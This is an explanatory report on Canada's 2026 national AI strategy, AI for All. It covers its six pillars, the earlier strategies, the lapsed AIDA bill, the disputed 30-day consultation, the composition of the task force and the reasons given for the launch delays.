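# Canada's 2026 national AI strategy: the delay, the release and the plan

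## Carney's announcement and Canada's earlier AI policy

AI for All is Canada's national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI). Prime Minister Mark Carney launched it on June 4, 2026, about five months after the date his AI minister, Evan Solomon, had first promised. The five-year plan covers privacy law, the testing of AI models, worker training, business use of AI, data centres, finance for Canadian AI companies and alliances with other countries.

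On Wednesday, May 27, Carney gave the first firm indication of when the strategy would be released. He told reporters "It's coming out next week" on his way into a meeting of Liberal members of Parliament, according to Karadeglija (2026), in *National artificial intelligence strategy to be released next week, Carney says*. He offered no further details. Erika Dupuis, a spokesperson for Solomon's office, told Global News by email that the strategy was "imminent" but that the office was not yet confirming a launch date. Solomon had by then missed two of his own target dates, the end of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026.

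The government had already outlined the strategy in its spring economic statement, a fiscal update that comes between budgets. The statement listed six "pillars", which included new privacy and online safety laws, computing infrastructure under Canadian control, support for Canadian AI companies, AI training for the public and coordination with allies. Solomon had said in May that the strategy would also consider the effects of AI on the labour market. One passage of the spring statement, on the gains that will come from "putting it to work across the Canadian economy", reappears word for word in the finished strategy, so the government had evidently settled the structure and at least some of the wording before Carney spoke.

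He gave the launch speech eight days later at Toronto General Hospital. The day's promises included a program to apply AI to practical public problems, starting with 200 million Canadian dollars for health care. In the speech, which the Prime Minister's Office published as *Prime Minister Carney launches Canada’s new national artificial intelligence strategy*, Carney named three guiding principles: trust, opportunity and sovereignty. Under trust, he promised to protect Canadians' data, privacy and children. He described opportunity as giving workers, businesses and students the tools and training to use AI, and sovereignty as Canadians' ability to make their own choices about how AI "is built, governed, and used". He also announced targets for growth, jobs and business use of AI. The best known is to raise the share of businesses using AI from about 12 percent to 60 percent by 2034.

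### The six pillars

*Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) is a 50-page document from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal department responsible for industry and research. ISED links the strategy's three principles by arguing that Canadians will benefit from AI only if they use it, and will use it only if they trust it. It also argues that the benefits will stay in Canada only if Canadians have the skills to take advantage of them and some control over the underlying technology. Adoption, meaning the everyday use of AI by people, firms and public services, is the middle step in this argument, and ISED assigns each pillar to one of the principles on either side of it.

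| Pillar | Principle | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Protecting Canadians and Safeguarding our Democracy | Trust | Privacy and online safety laws, AI safety research and testing, secure government systems |
| 2. Empowering Canadians | Opportunity | AI training and education, work placements, Canadian languages and culture |
| 3. Powering Shared Prosperity | Opportunity | Business adoption, above all among small and medium-sized firms, and better public services |
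| 4. Building the Canadian Sovereign AI Foundation | Sovereignty | Computing infrastructure under Canadian governance, researchers and talent |
| 5. Scaling Canadian Champions | Sovereignty | Growth capital for AI companies, government as an early customer |
| 6. Building Trusted Partnerships and Global Alliances | Trust | Common standards, joint investment, access to foreign markets |

The sorting is less strict than it looks in the table. ISED and the Prime Minister's Office, in its official release, both put alliances under trust, but Carney put them under sovereignty in his speech the same day. He said Canada would build what it could at home, turn to allies for what it could not build, and buy elsewhere only as a last resort. The principles are mostly a way of presenting the plan. ISED lists the commitments as "key actions" under the pillars. Five priority sectors apply across all six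 pillars: health and life sciences, energy and natural resources, transportation, agriculture, and manufacturing and robotics.

### The strategies of 2017 and 2021

Canada adopted an earlier national AI strategy in 2017. *The Pan-Canadian AI Strategy*, from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), describes it as the first in the world. CIFAR has an interest in that claim because the government chose it to run the program.

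The worry in 2017 was that Canada was losing its AI researchers. Researchers in Canada, including Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto, had done much of the early work on the methods behind modern AI. In March 2013, Google bought DNNresearch, a startup Hinton had founded with two graduate students. According to The Logic, a Canadian business news outlet, other firms then hired professors and students away to the United States, and university administrators and executives lobbied Ottawa for money to keep them. The federal budget of March 2017 gave CIFAR $125 million for this purpose. Amii (2017) announced the program that week as a way to "enhance research and recruit talent" and to link universities in Montréal, Toronto-Waterloo and Edmonton.

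Its goals were academic. George Washington University's *Canada AI Strategy* lists them as more AI researchers and skilled graduates, more collaboration between the institutes, a national research community, and Canadian leadership in thinking about the economic, ethical and legal consequences of AI. Much of the money funded the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, research posts meant to attract leading scientists to Canadian universities and keep them there.

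The program also supported three national AI institutes, which appear throughout the 2026 strategy. Amii, the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute in Edmonton, does research and, according to ISED, trains 125,000 students a year in AI skills. Mila, in Montréal, incubated LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025 to develop AI systems that are safe by design. Some researchers at the Vector Institute in Toronto work on medical uses of AI such as cancer detection.

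The government renewed the strategy in its 2021 budget with $443.8 million, and Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2024) dates the formal launch of this second phase to June 2022. ISED's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* lists three parts to the new phase: commercialization, technical standards, and talent and research. The stated emphasis moved toward business, but nearly half of the money, $208 million over ten years, went to CIFAR for talent and research. The three institutes shared up to $60 million for helping businesses adopt AI, and the Standards Council of Canada received $8.6 million. The fall economic statement of 2024 added a further $174 million.

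ISED dates this second phase from 2021 to 2031, so AI for All began while that program still had years to run. The new strategy also addressed a different problem. The 2017 plan responded to a shortage of researchers, but by 2026 ISED wrote that Canada was a leader in research and that its innovation "has not yet translated into broad use".

### The failed AI law and the new minister

The government tried to regulate AI separately from its two earlier strategies, neither of which included regulation. In June 2022, the month it launched the second phase, it tabled the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) as part of Bill C-27, which was mainly about privacy. According to the law firm Fasken (2025), AIDA would have set up a framework for regulating AI systems in commercial use. The rest of the bill would have replaced Canada's private-sector privacy law, then nearly 25 years old, and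 created a data protection tribunal.

According to a commentary on Mondaq, a site that carries articles by lawyers, AIDA's appearance in a privacy bill surprised many people, and many saw the lack of significant consultation with industry or civil society beforehand as a serious fault. Two and a half years later, the bill was still in the House of Commons. The industry committee was reviewing it clause by clause when the parliamentary session ended, according to the law firm Gowling WLG.

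The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) and a separate online harms bill, C-63, both lapsed on January 6, 2025, when the Governor General accepted Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's request to prorogue Parliament. Prorogation ends a session and all bills that have not passed. To revive such a bill, a government has to reintroduce it and, as the law firm Blakes (2025) explains, take it through three readings in the House of Commons and three in the Senate. *The Death of Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (Attard-Frost, 2025) described AIDA's goal of a comprehensive framework as ambitious.

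Wagner (2025), a lawyer at Gowling WLG, noted that the March 23 call for an April 28 election made the timing and substance of privacy reform even more uncertain. Carney's Liberals won, and he appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation. Solomon became responsible for producing a new strategy.

That strategy does not bring AIDA back. The key actions under its first pillar include a privacy law, online safety laws and an apparently voluntary certification program for trustworthy AI products, but no general AI statute. The pillar also includes more money for the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI), the federal body that researches AI risks and evaluates AI models.

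### What a strategy can and cannot do

AI for All, like other Canadian government strategies, is a statement of what ministers intend. Companies can ignore it and ministers can drop parts of it without breaking the law, and it gives nobody a right they can enforce in court. Parliament has to pass legislation to make the plan binding and approve any money the government spends on it.

ISED's statement that "Canada will introduce online safety laws" is a promise to put a bill before Parliament, which may amend it, delay it or let it lapse. Ministers can take other actions without a new law, provided they have the funds, such as negotiating with allies, favouring Canadian suppliers within existing government purchasing rules, or setting up a certification program. The department describes the plan as "dynamic" and says the government will keep reviewing and updating it.

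The 2017 strategy was easier to carry out because the budget that announced it also funded it, and paying for research posts required no new rules. Much of the first pillar of AI for All depends on legislation, and the previous government failed to pass its own AI bill.

Its chances in Parliament are better this time because the Liberals have a majority. That majority lets the minister in charge of the online safety bill decide which opposition amendments to take seriously, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). Even a law that passes may leave much undecided. In *Regulator First, Rules Later* (2026), the legal scholar Michael Geist counts roughly 50 key decisions in that bill that Parliament would leave to cabinet and to a regulator that does not yet exist. Platforms would not know their exact duties until those bodies had acted.

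On the day of the launch, Conservatives and independent experts made a related complaint, calling the strategy "very short on details" in Global News' *5 things missing from Canada’s AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts*. A strategy can be useful without a timetable, but it is then hard to tell whether a promise has been delayed or abandoned.

### Timeline, September 2025 to December 2026

- **September 2025:** The government names a 28-member AI Strategy Task Force to advise it.
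- **October 2025:** It holds a 30-day public consultation.
- **December 2025:** It introduces the Protecting Victims Act, which would ban the distribution of non-consensual sexual deepfakes. Solomon's first deadline for the strategy passes at the end of the month.
- **February 2026:** The government publishes the findings of the consultation. Canada and Germany launch the Sovereign Technology Alliance, a technology partnership.
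- **March 2026:** The first quarter ends, and with it Solomon's second deadline.
- **May 27, 2026:** Carney says that the strategy will come out the following week.
- **June 4, 2026:** Carney launches AI for All at Toronto General Hospital.
- **June 10, 2026:** The government introduces its online safety bill, C-34, which would bar children under 16 from social media, as reported in The Canadian Press' *Ottawa moves to ban kids under 16 from social media* (2026).
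- **June 15, 2026:** It introduces a privacy bill, C-36, which Gittens, Promislow and colleagues (2026), in *Bill C-36 and Canadian Privacy Reform*, describe as a further step in carrying out the strategy.
- **September 2026:** Parliament returns from its summer break with C-36 still undecided, according to Rijo (2026), in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*.
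- **October 21, 2026:** The House of Commons begins its second-reading debate on C-34.
- **November 5, 2026:** The government presents its 2026 budget, with a pledge of 500 megawatts of Canadian-controlled computing capacity for AI that Nichols (2026), in *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government’s 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge*, covers.
- **November 26, 2026:** The government adds $700 million to the AI Compute Access Fund, which helps companies pay for computing power, and so brings it to $1 billion, as reported by Stan (2026), in *Canada adds C$700M to its AI compute fund, favouring home-grown clouds*. Carney had promised the same sum at the launch in June.
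- **December 5, 2026:** C-34 is before the heritage committee of the House of Commons with one day of public testimony left. MediaPolicy.ca expects the committee to turn to amendments in the new year.

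## The 30-day consultation and the advisers

Evan Solomon sought advice on the new strategy from the public and a task force of experts in October 2025. ISED ran an online survey that anyone could answer, while the task force members, whom Solomon had named in late September, consulted people in their own fields. The survey and the task force each had about a month, and the government called the exercise a "national sprint". The strategy had been due at the end of 2026. Solomon brought it forward by a year because Canada "can't afford to wait", according to *Minister Evan Solomon reveals Canada’s AI Task Force* on the Canadian technology news site BetaKit.

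### The survey

The survey was open from October 1 to October 31. ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), the summary of results published the following February, includes the survey's 26 questions, which fall under eight themes. Ten questions concern putting AI to use and building companies around it: three on adoption, three on commercialization and four on helping Canadian AI firms grow. The research and talent theme has four questions, and the themes of safety and public trust, skills, infrastructure, and security have three each.

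Most of the questions ask how to do something the government already meant to do. One asks which supports "would make our champions own the podium", and another asks how government and industry can "accelerate responsible uptake". The safety questions are more open, and one asks what regulations AI products need. None of the 26 questions asks about job losses, the environmental cost of data centres or the use of artists' work to train AI, but many people raised these subjects in their answers.

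More than 11,300 people and organizations took part and gave about 64,600 answers, an average of fewer than six each. Some 83 percent answered as individuals, but ISED knows little else about the respondents. ISED's web page *Engagements on Canada’s next AI strategy* lists technology as the largest sector, at 35 percent, but only 1,860 respondents named a sector. Among the 3,132 who gave a location for their organization, 7.6 percent were in Quebec, which has more than a fifth of Canada's population. Respondents also chose whether to take part, so their answers are better evidence of what worries people than of how many Canadians share each worry.

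### How ISED sorted the answers

ISED used software to do much of the reading. It ran the answers through SimpleSurvey, a survey tool that picks out keywords, topics and sentiment, and through its own "classification pipeline". The pipeline used four large language models, which are AI systems trained on text: Command A from the Canadian company Cohere, and GPT-5 nano, Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash from the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models cleaned up the answers and sorted them into themes and subthemes. ISED processed the task force's reports in the same way. It then drafted the summary from the models' output and copied some of it directly.

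Human reviewers checked at several stages whether the categories made sense and whether the system put at least 90 percent of answers in the right one. ISED also consulted outside research experts, who suggested using the task force's reports to refine the search for minority opinions.

A success rate of 90 percent could still leave about 6,500 answers in the wrong category. That many errors would matter little for a concern that thousands of people raised, but they could hide one that only a few dozen did. ISED did not explain how it defined success or what prompts it gave the models, according to BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation*. In *Canada’s new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, the political scientist Blair Attard-Frost also asked whether personal data had left the country, since three of the four models were American. Attard-Frost noted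 that respondents could not opt out of having a model process their answers.

The 90 percent test covered only the sorting, so it could not show whether the finished text gave each view its proper weight. The text also contains almost no numbers that would help a reader judge this. For example, ISED wrote that respondents "strongly emphasized" the need for AI talent, but BetaKit pointed out that ISED did not say who those respondents were or how many there were.

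ISED published the survey data and all the task force reports, so outsiders could check its work. Teresa Scassa, a University of Ottawa law professor who was otherwise critical of the process, wrote in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that this should become standard government practice.

### What the February summary reported

The government published the summary on February 2, 2026, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). It describes respondents who liked the idea of a Canadian AI industry but were wary of AI itself. They wanted better pay and funding for researchers, Canadian-controlled computing power, early government purchases from Canadian companies, and AI education in schools, workplaces and libraries. Many were sceptical of generative AI, which produces text and images, and wanted strict regulation with penalties. Some also called for independent audits, certification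 of AI systems according to risk, and strict liability laws, under which a company pays for harm even if nobody proves it was careless. Respondents also asked that AI companies get consent before using creative work and pay fairly for it.

ISED described opinion as divided between optimism and scepticism. BetaKit counted keywords in the answers and found ethical harms about as prominent as economic growth (*We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation*). Polling suggests that the wariness extended beyond the respondents. In a 2025 Abacus Data poll that BetaKit cites, 61 percent of Canadians saw AI as a threat that could harm jobs, privacy and social stability.

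The summary also covers the task force's reports, but the accuracy of that part is disputed. For *An Illusion of Consensus*, Geist (2026) had two AI tools summarize the same 32 reports and compared the results with ISED's version. He found the advisers had been much blunter. They wrote that Canada's problem was execution, not research, and some blamed slow government purchasing and funding decisions. Others thought grants shielded companies from the market without bringing them customers. The advisers disagreed on regulation. Some wanted to move quickly, while others feared that broad rules would slow adoption and put Canadian firms at a disadvantage. According to Geist, ISED presented this disagreement as a settled consensus on trust.

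Geist relied on AI summaries himself, but a reporter who read all 348 pages for BetaKit's *We read every submission from Canada’s AI task force* similarly found that members largely agreed on the problems but differed widely on what to do. Dan Debow, chair of the advocacy group Build Canada, wanted "clear and lightweight" rules and no revival of AIDA. Mary Wells, dean of engineering at the University of Waterloo, wanted "red lines" to keep AI out of the riskiest uses, and an independent regulator, ombudsman or commissioner to monitor the government's own use of AI.

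Scassa noticed a similar softening in how ISED treated the public's answers. The body of the summary reports repeated calls for regulation, but the conclusion reduces these to "regulatory clarity" and streamlined frameworks, with certification, audits and AI education as the basis of public trust. She called this a "rather convenient consensus" around the government's likely plans. She slightly overstates the point, because the conclusion keeps the request for strict liability laws in a passage on security.

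### Who sat on the task force

Solomon announced 26 task force members in September 2025 and later added Sarah Ryan, a researcher at the Canadian Union of Public Employees (CUPE), and Doyin Adeyemi, a law and business student at the University of Toronto. Adeyemi joined after 60 Black academics, professionals and allies wrote to Carney and Solomon on October 15 to object that the task force had no Black member. One of the organizers describes the campaign in Policy Options (2025).

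ISED's membership page gives no criteria for choosing the members. Solomon said only that many people had wanted to join and that the result was balanced in "all sorts of ways". He gave each member one of the survey's eight themes and asked them to consult their networks and report in November. According to a statement in the University of Waterloo's *Dean Mary Wells named to high-profile task force on AI*, the work was to produce "bold, pragmatic and actionable recommendations". Scassa objected to the reliance on members' networks, comparing it to "insider networking" in a Canadian Press story published by the radio station CKOM. The members delivered 32 reports, because some wrote more than one. ISED now describes the task force as a temporary body that has completed its mandate.

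Within days of the announcement, critics complained that the group leaned too far toward industry, and Karadeglija was still reporting that criticism the week before the strategy came out. It can be checked against the official list in ISED's *AI Strategy Task Force*. The table below groups members by their main post on that list.

| Affiliation | Members | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Industry: companies and investors | Blais (Moov.AI), Covent (technology executive), Gibson (VDURA), Gutiw (CGI), Keating (CoLab), Laplante (Royal Bank of Canada), Neufeld (samdesk), Pichette (Inovia Capital), Pineau (Cohere), Rae (Aptum), Serbinis (League), Têtu (Coveo) | 12 |
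| Industry: business groups and start-up programs | Bergen (Council of Canadian Innovators), Debow (Build Canada), Sennik (Creative Destruction Lab) | 3 |
| Academia | Adeyemi, Agrawal, Bowling, Gupta, Murphy, Naylor, Owen, Wells | 8 |
| Civil society: non-profits and think tanks | Bruce (Centre for International Governance Innovation), Ouimette (Digital Moment), Ramadori (LawZero), Vinson (First Nations Technology Council) | 4 |
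| Labour | Ryan (CUPE) | 1 |

Industry held 15 of the 28 seats, or 54 percent. Without the business groups and start-up programs, it held 12, or 43 percent, which was still the largest block. A few classifications are debatable. Ajay Agrawal, for instance, is a University of Toronto professor who also founded Creative Destruction Lab, a program for start-ups. Counting him under industry would bring its total to 16.

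The critics are therefore right that industry had the most seats, though its majority was narrow and depends on who counts as industry. People from industry held nine of the ten seats on adoption, commercialization and scaling companies, but only one of the four on safety and public trust. Joelle Pineau of Cohere, which sells AI models, held that seat. No member came from a human rights, environmental or arts organization.

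Not all members from industry asked for help for their own sector. James Neufeld of samdesk, which makes a crisis alert service, complained that grants tie up talent in "zombie" companies with no real customers. But Patrick Pichette, whose firm has invested in Cohere, urged the government to name and support national champions such as Cohere. Academics, including Wells, made the most detailed proposals for binding rules. Adeyemi wanted a ban on some high-risk uses and a safety law for chatbots. Taylor Owen, who founded a research centre on media and democracy, wanted a commission with the power to investigate online harms, including those from AI. With more members from outside industry, the task force would probably have pressed harder for regulation.

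### The open letter and the government's replies

The critics made their fullest case in an open letter to Solomon and Industry Minister Mélanie Joly, which the British Columbia Civil Liberties Association (BCCLA) hosts as *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject “National Sprint” on AI Strategy*. By the association's count, more than 160 organizations and experts signed it, including PEN Canada, YWCA Canada and both Canadian sections of Amnesty International. The French version, Amnistie internationale's *Lettre ouverte au ministre de l’Intelligence artificielle et de l’Innovation numérique* (2025), is dated October 31, the last day of the survey.

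The signatories demanded a new deadline of February 2, 2026, a more representative task force and a rewritten survey. They listed ten kinds of harm that they said AI was already causing, from wage discrimination by algorithm to sexual deepfakes, and called the earlier consultation on AIDA "similarly flawed". They said they would not take part until the government met their demands. At least one signatory, the digital rights group OpenMedia, took part anyway and describes its submission in *Canada's Consultation for AI Strategy Sidelines Public Interest*.

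The signatories argued that groups with few resources could not write an informed answer on such a broad subject in 30 days. Solomon had already defended the schedule when he announced the task force, saying that a longer process would produce outdated policy and "We can't talk ourselves to death on this." Some outside experts agreed, including Joel Blit, an economist at the University of Waterloo, who told The Canadian Press that he liked the urgency but called a 30-day timeline "almost unheard of". Later delays supported the critics' case. In October, Solomon still expected to finish by the end of the year, but the government published its summary on the day the signatories had proposed as the new deadline, and the strategy took four more months.

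The letter's signatories also wanted members who could speak for the communities that AI harms. CUPE made a similar complaint in November, even though one of its own researchers had by then joined the task force. CUPE (2025) wrote that the task force seemed to favour "commercial or institutional interests" and asked for seats for more unions. Another coalition proposed a separate civil society council alongside the task force (Future of Good, *Canada’s AI Task Force needs a Civil Society and Communities council*). Solomon had conceded at the launch that the list "ain't going to be perfect", and his spokesperson told The Canadian Press that it included a diverse group from across the country and across sectors. Diversity of region and sector does not address the complaint about missing expertise in human rights and labour. The two late additions partly addressed it, but the government did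 not rebuild the task force.

The signatories objected to the survey's "leading language, predetermined framing" and emphasis on business. A Canadian Press story on meadowlakeNOW noted that only three of the 26 questions dealt with safety and public trust. Including the questions on security brings the total to six. ISED did not rewrite the questions, and Scassa observed that the summary does not mention the controversy. People still gave critical answers, but the slanted questions affected where ISED reported the criticism. Warnings about an AI bubble, for instance, appeared under the heading "Scaling champions and attracting investments".

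The critics then ran their own consultation. The People's Consultation on AI opened on January 21, 2026 (Future of Good, *People’s Consultation on AI launched as antidote to Canada’s 30-day rapid sprint*), and accepted submissions until March 15 (Carolino, 2026, *People’s Consultation on AI offers alternative to 30-day public consultation*). It suggested questions, such as how AI had affected people's lives, but participants could write about whatever they thought important. In its launch announcement, BCCLA (2026) complained that AI was assessing the official survey's responses "rather than public officials", which is not quite fair given the human checks that ISED describes.

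The People's Consultation drew 65 submissions, according to Future of Good's *People's Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds*. Several cited the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had closed the shooter's ChatGPT account over violent activity before the attack but had not told the police. Cynthia Khoo sent the collection to Carney and his ministers on March 30, two months before the strategy came out (*Submissions from the People's Consultation on AI*, 2026). The submissions are weak evidence of public opinion next to the official survey's 11,300 respondents. They were valuable because they let groups that had refused to answer the government's questions put their arguments on record.

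### What reached the final strategy

In his foreword to AI for All, Solomon wrote that this was "exactly the pragmatic and prudent approach" Canadians had asked for. The strategy includes several requests from the summary. Respondents wanted a national AI literacy strategy that used libraries, and Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada promised a National AI Literacy Initiative with public libraries as partners. Respondents also wanted certification, and the strategy includes a Canada Trusted AI Certification program. Both the public and the task force wanted the government to be an early customer for Canadian AI companies, and this became part of the fifth pillar.

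It is hard to know how much of this the consultation caused. BetaKit noted that many of the summary's findings, including those on Canadian-controlled computing and government purchasing, matched what Carney and Solomon had already been advocating. The consultation is more likely to have influenced the AI Missions Program, which Carney announced at the launch and which begins with health care. Task force member Cari Covent had proposed "AI Mission Canada" programs, with tools to cut hospital wait times as an example, and Agrawal had suggested a similar set of large public projects.

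The strategy does much less with the public's requests for binding rules. Respondents asked the government to regulate AI according to risk and penalize companies that break the rules. The promised privacy and online safety laws will cover some of the same harms, but the first pillar contains no general AI law. Its key actions also do not include the strict liability laws that the summary listed among its main themes.

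Creators had asked for the right to decide whether AI companies could use their work, and for fair payment if they did. In the strategy's culture section, ISED offers them a $50 million Creative Technology Program to help them use AI "on their own terms", but makes no commitment on consent or payment.

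## The delay and the change of emphasis

Evan Solomon expected the task force's reports in November 2025, about a month before his first deadline for the strategy, but the strategy didn't come out until June 2026. In the meantime, he talked more about safety and jobs, and observers suggested that public opinion, a mass shooting and Canada's new alliances had changed the government's approach. The dates of his statements support some of these explanations better than others.

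### The missed deadlines

At an AI conference in Montréal in September 2025, Solomon first promised that the strategy would come out that year, "almost two years ahead of schedule", according to Global News' *Ottawa’s ‘refreshed’ AI strategy delayed to next year, minister says* (2025). On December 3 he told the House of Commons science and research committee that it would arrive "in the new year". He gave no reason for the delay and said the strategy was still ahead of schedule. Kelly DeRidder, a Conservative member of the committee, told him, "We don’t need a new mission statement, minister, we need a strategy."

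In January, Carney's cabinet discussed the plans at a retreat in Quebec City and invited Joelle Pineau of Cohere, a member of the task force, to the discussion. Solomon now planned to release the strategy in the first quarter but would not say whether it would include funding (Osman, 2026, *Updated AI strategy to be Ottawa’s focus in Q1, Solomon says*). The target had not changed by February 2 (Boynton, 2026, *AI strategy must prioritize trust as Canadians voice skepticism*). On March 31, the last day of the quarter, Solomon instead said the strategy would come "very soon".

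| Date | Expected release | Reason given for the delay |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | By the end of 2025 | |
| December 3, 2025 | "In the new year" | None |
| January 23, 2026 | First quarter of 2026 | None reported |
| March 31, 2026 | "Very soon" | Other issues and parliamentary business |
| April 27, 2026 | "Very soon", perhaps within a month | More consultation, because AI was changing quickly |
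| May 4, 2026 | "Very soon" | Changes in the industry and in AI's effects, more consultation |
| May 7, 2026 | No date | None reported |
| May 27, 2026 | The following week (Carney) | |
| June 4, 2026 | Release | |

The strategy came out five months after the first deadline Solomon set and nine weeks after his second, but still earlier than the government had originally planned. His September remark implies an original date in late 2027, while BetaKit had reported the end of 2026.

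The effects of the delay are hard to measure. In April, researchers and industry leaders told Global News that grants and investment were still flowing, but that they found it difficult to plan long-term without knowing where regulation was heading. "We are still waiting for the signal," said Julien Billot, who runs Scale AI, a federally funded organization that invests in business use of AI. Valérie Pisano, the head of Mila, thought it more important to get the strategy right than to get it quickly, but she also warned that the gap between technology and policy was growing every week.

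### Solomon's explanations

Solomon gave two different explanations for the delay. On March 31 he said the strategy was "ready to go" but that other issues and parliamentary business had pushed back the launch (Hemmadi, 2026, *New AI strategy is ‘ready to go’ but delayed by world events*). Four weeks later he told Global News that he was still consulting citizens and interest groups, saying, "We’re going to get it right." On May 4 he said that the industry had "changed dramatically" since the autumn consultation and mentioned recent meetings with labour leaders, environmentalists and young people, according to CKOM.

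A finished strategy waiting only for a launch date should not need another round of consultation. Both accounts could be true if Solomon had a complete draft in March and kept revising it, and he did say on March 31 that the government was open to adding new measures. Outsiders cannot tell how much he changed without seeing that draft.

Solomon met with more than a dozen unions in late April, including the Canadian Labour Congress and Unifor, according to BetaKit's *Canada to create AI and Labour Advisory Council, Solomon says*. But he told BetaKit that he had wanted to assure union leaders that the government was writing the strategy "with labour in mind", which suggests that he had already decided on the general direction. The spring economic statement, released the same week, already promised "pro-worker" AI. The unions may have had more influence on the details, such as the labour advisory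 group that he announced on May 7. He said that day that the government was interested in "pragmatic uses" of AI, not "the pom poms or the pitchforks" of its fans and opponents, according to Hemmadi (2026), in *Ottawa to enlist advisors on AI’s impact on workers*.

His claim that AI was changing quickly also has support. In April, Anthropic held back its model Claude Mythos from public release because it was so good at finding security weaknesses in software. The Senate of Canada's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that Solomon met the company's leaders on the morning of April 14 and discussed the model with senators later that day. The final strategy includes a promise to work with leading AI companies against cyber threats from advanced systems. But Solomon did not say to the senators that Mythos was delaying the strategy, and he again said they would see the strategy "very soon".

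The other explanation is harder to check because Hemmadi's report does not identify the issues or the parliamentary business. The first delay has no official explanation. ISED may still have been working through the consultation, since it did not publish the results until February, but Solomon did not say so.

### What changed in the message

The week before the launch, Karadeglija wrote that the government had "at first signalled an adoption-focused approach" and that the public conversation had since moved toward safety and social impacts. That shift in public debate does not show that the strategy also changed. Solomon's first speech as minister is a starting point for judging whether it did.

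In Ottawa on June 10, 2025, AI minister Evan Solomon said Canada would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation", according to Global News' *AI minister says focus is more on economic benefits, less on regulation* (2025). His regulatory focus would be privacy and data protection. He compared AI innovation to a bucking bronco and said he did not want to saddle it, only to make sure it "doesn't kick people in the face". He also argued that international limits on AI had failed because the United States and China did not want them. Laws that held back innovation could cause a "terrible productivity loss", he said, as quoted in BetaKit's *AI minister Evan Solomon wary of overdoing regulation*.

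The four priorities in the speech were building up the AI industry, increasing adoption, earning public trust and securing Canadian sovereignty over the technology. The table compares them with the six pillars in the Government of Canada's *Spring Economic Update 2026*, published on April 28, and with the final strategy.

| | First speech, June 2025 | Spring economic statement, April 2026 | AI for All, June 2026 |
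|---|---|---|---|
| First item | Growth of the AI industry | Protecting Canadians and democracy | Protecting Canadians and democracy |
| Adoption | Second of four priorities | In the title of the third pillar | Gone from that title, but still the source of AI's benefits |
| Regulation | Privacy and data first, more in steps | Privacy and online safety laws | Privacy and online safety laws, with a mention of chatbots |
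| Workers and skills | Not a separate priority | Second pillar, plus "pro-worker" AI in the third | The same |
| Canadian industry and sovereignty | Two of four priorities | Fourth and fifth pillars | The same |
| Other countries | Canada should not regulate alone | Sixth pillar | The same |

The government added two large subjects, skills and online safety, and moved trust from third place to first. Global News' *What's in the AI strategy?* (2026) quotes Sonja Solomun of McGill University's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, who saw a "discernible shift" in that order. She also noticed that the spring pillars left out rules for chatbots, a way to hold AI companies accountable and the environmental impact of data centres. The final strategy mentions chatbots, but Marc Miller, the culture minister, had promised in April that his online harms bill would cover them.

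After April, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada made only trivial edits to the six pillar descriptions and shortened one title, from "Powering AI Adoption for Shared Prosperity" to "Powering Shared Prosperity". The government had therefore settled its framing before Solomon explained himself on May 4 and 7.

Adoption remained important under the new title. ISED calls trust the "north star" of the strategy but also writes that "adoption will drive AI’s benefits for Canadians". It values trust largely as a condition for adoption. Solomon had made the same argument in September 2025, when he told the Montréal conference that "adoption moves at the speed of trust", and he repeated the line in the Senate in April. According to Lunau (2026), in the Walrus profile *Evan Solomon Wants Canada to Trust AI. Can We Trust Evan Solomon?*, in December he summed up his aims for the strategy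 as "Trust first" and was already calling "AI for all" his guiding principle.

Solomon's view of regulation changed less than his language. In 2025 he wanted rules that were "light, tight, and right", as Lunau reports. When Global News asked in February 2026 whether he still wanted to avoid too much regulation, he spoke of balancing Canadians' safety with rules that "allow for innovation". On launch day, Geist observed in *AI for All, Details to Follow* (2026) that the government framed the plan around trust, but that spending dominated the announcement and the government planned no AI-specific regulation. The next day's official release, *Minister Solomon highlights Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Government of Canada, 2026), opened with productivity and competitiveness.

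The government gave safety more prominence and promised more laws, but its main goal was still to get more people and businesses to use AI.

### Polls on trust and jobs

Canadians distrusted AI well before Solomon changed his emphasis. In the 2024 Edelman Trust Barometer, an international survey that Lunau cites, 31 percent of Canadians said they trusted AI, 19 points below the global average. She also cites a 2025 Leger survey in which 85 percent wanted the government to regulate AI for safe and ethical use. Ipsos published a survey of 30 countries in June 2025, the month of Solomon's first speech. According to Global News, Canadians were the least enthusiastic about products and services that use AI, with 31 percent excited and two-thirds nervous.

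The public was already wary when Solomon promised to put less emphasis on regulation. Polling could explain a change in 2026 only if public opinion had worsened or ministers had begun to take it more seriously. The surveys asked different questions, so they cannot show whether opinion worsened. In CKOM's story, Teresa Scassa, the law professor who had criticized the consultation, leaned toward the explanation that ministers were taking opinion more seriously. She said that concerns about AI had been "gathering momentum" and might demand more attention than the government had planned to give them, but she offered no inside knowledge of ministers' thinking.

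Polls did influence how ISED made its case. It cites a study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne that ranked Canada 42nd of 47 countries on trust in AI systems and 44th on AI training and literacy. It also reports that 34 percent of Canadians consider AI good for society, 36 percent consider it harmful, and half see it as a threat to humanity. ISED concludes from these figures that low literacy and low trust are "the binding constraints" on the use of AI, which supports training and reassurance as much as regulation.

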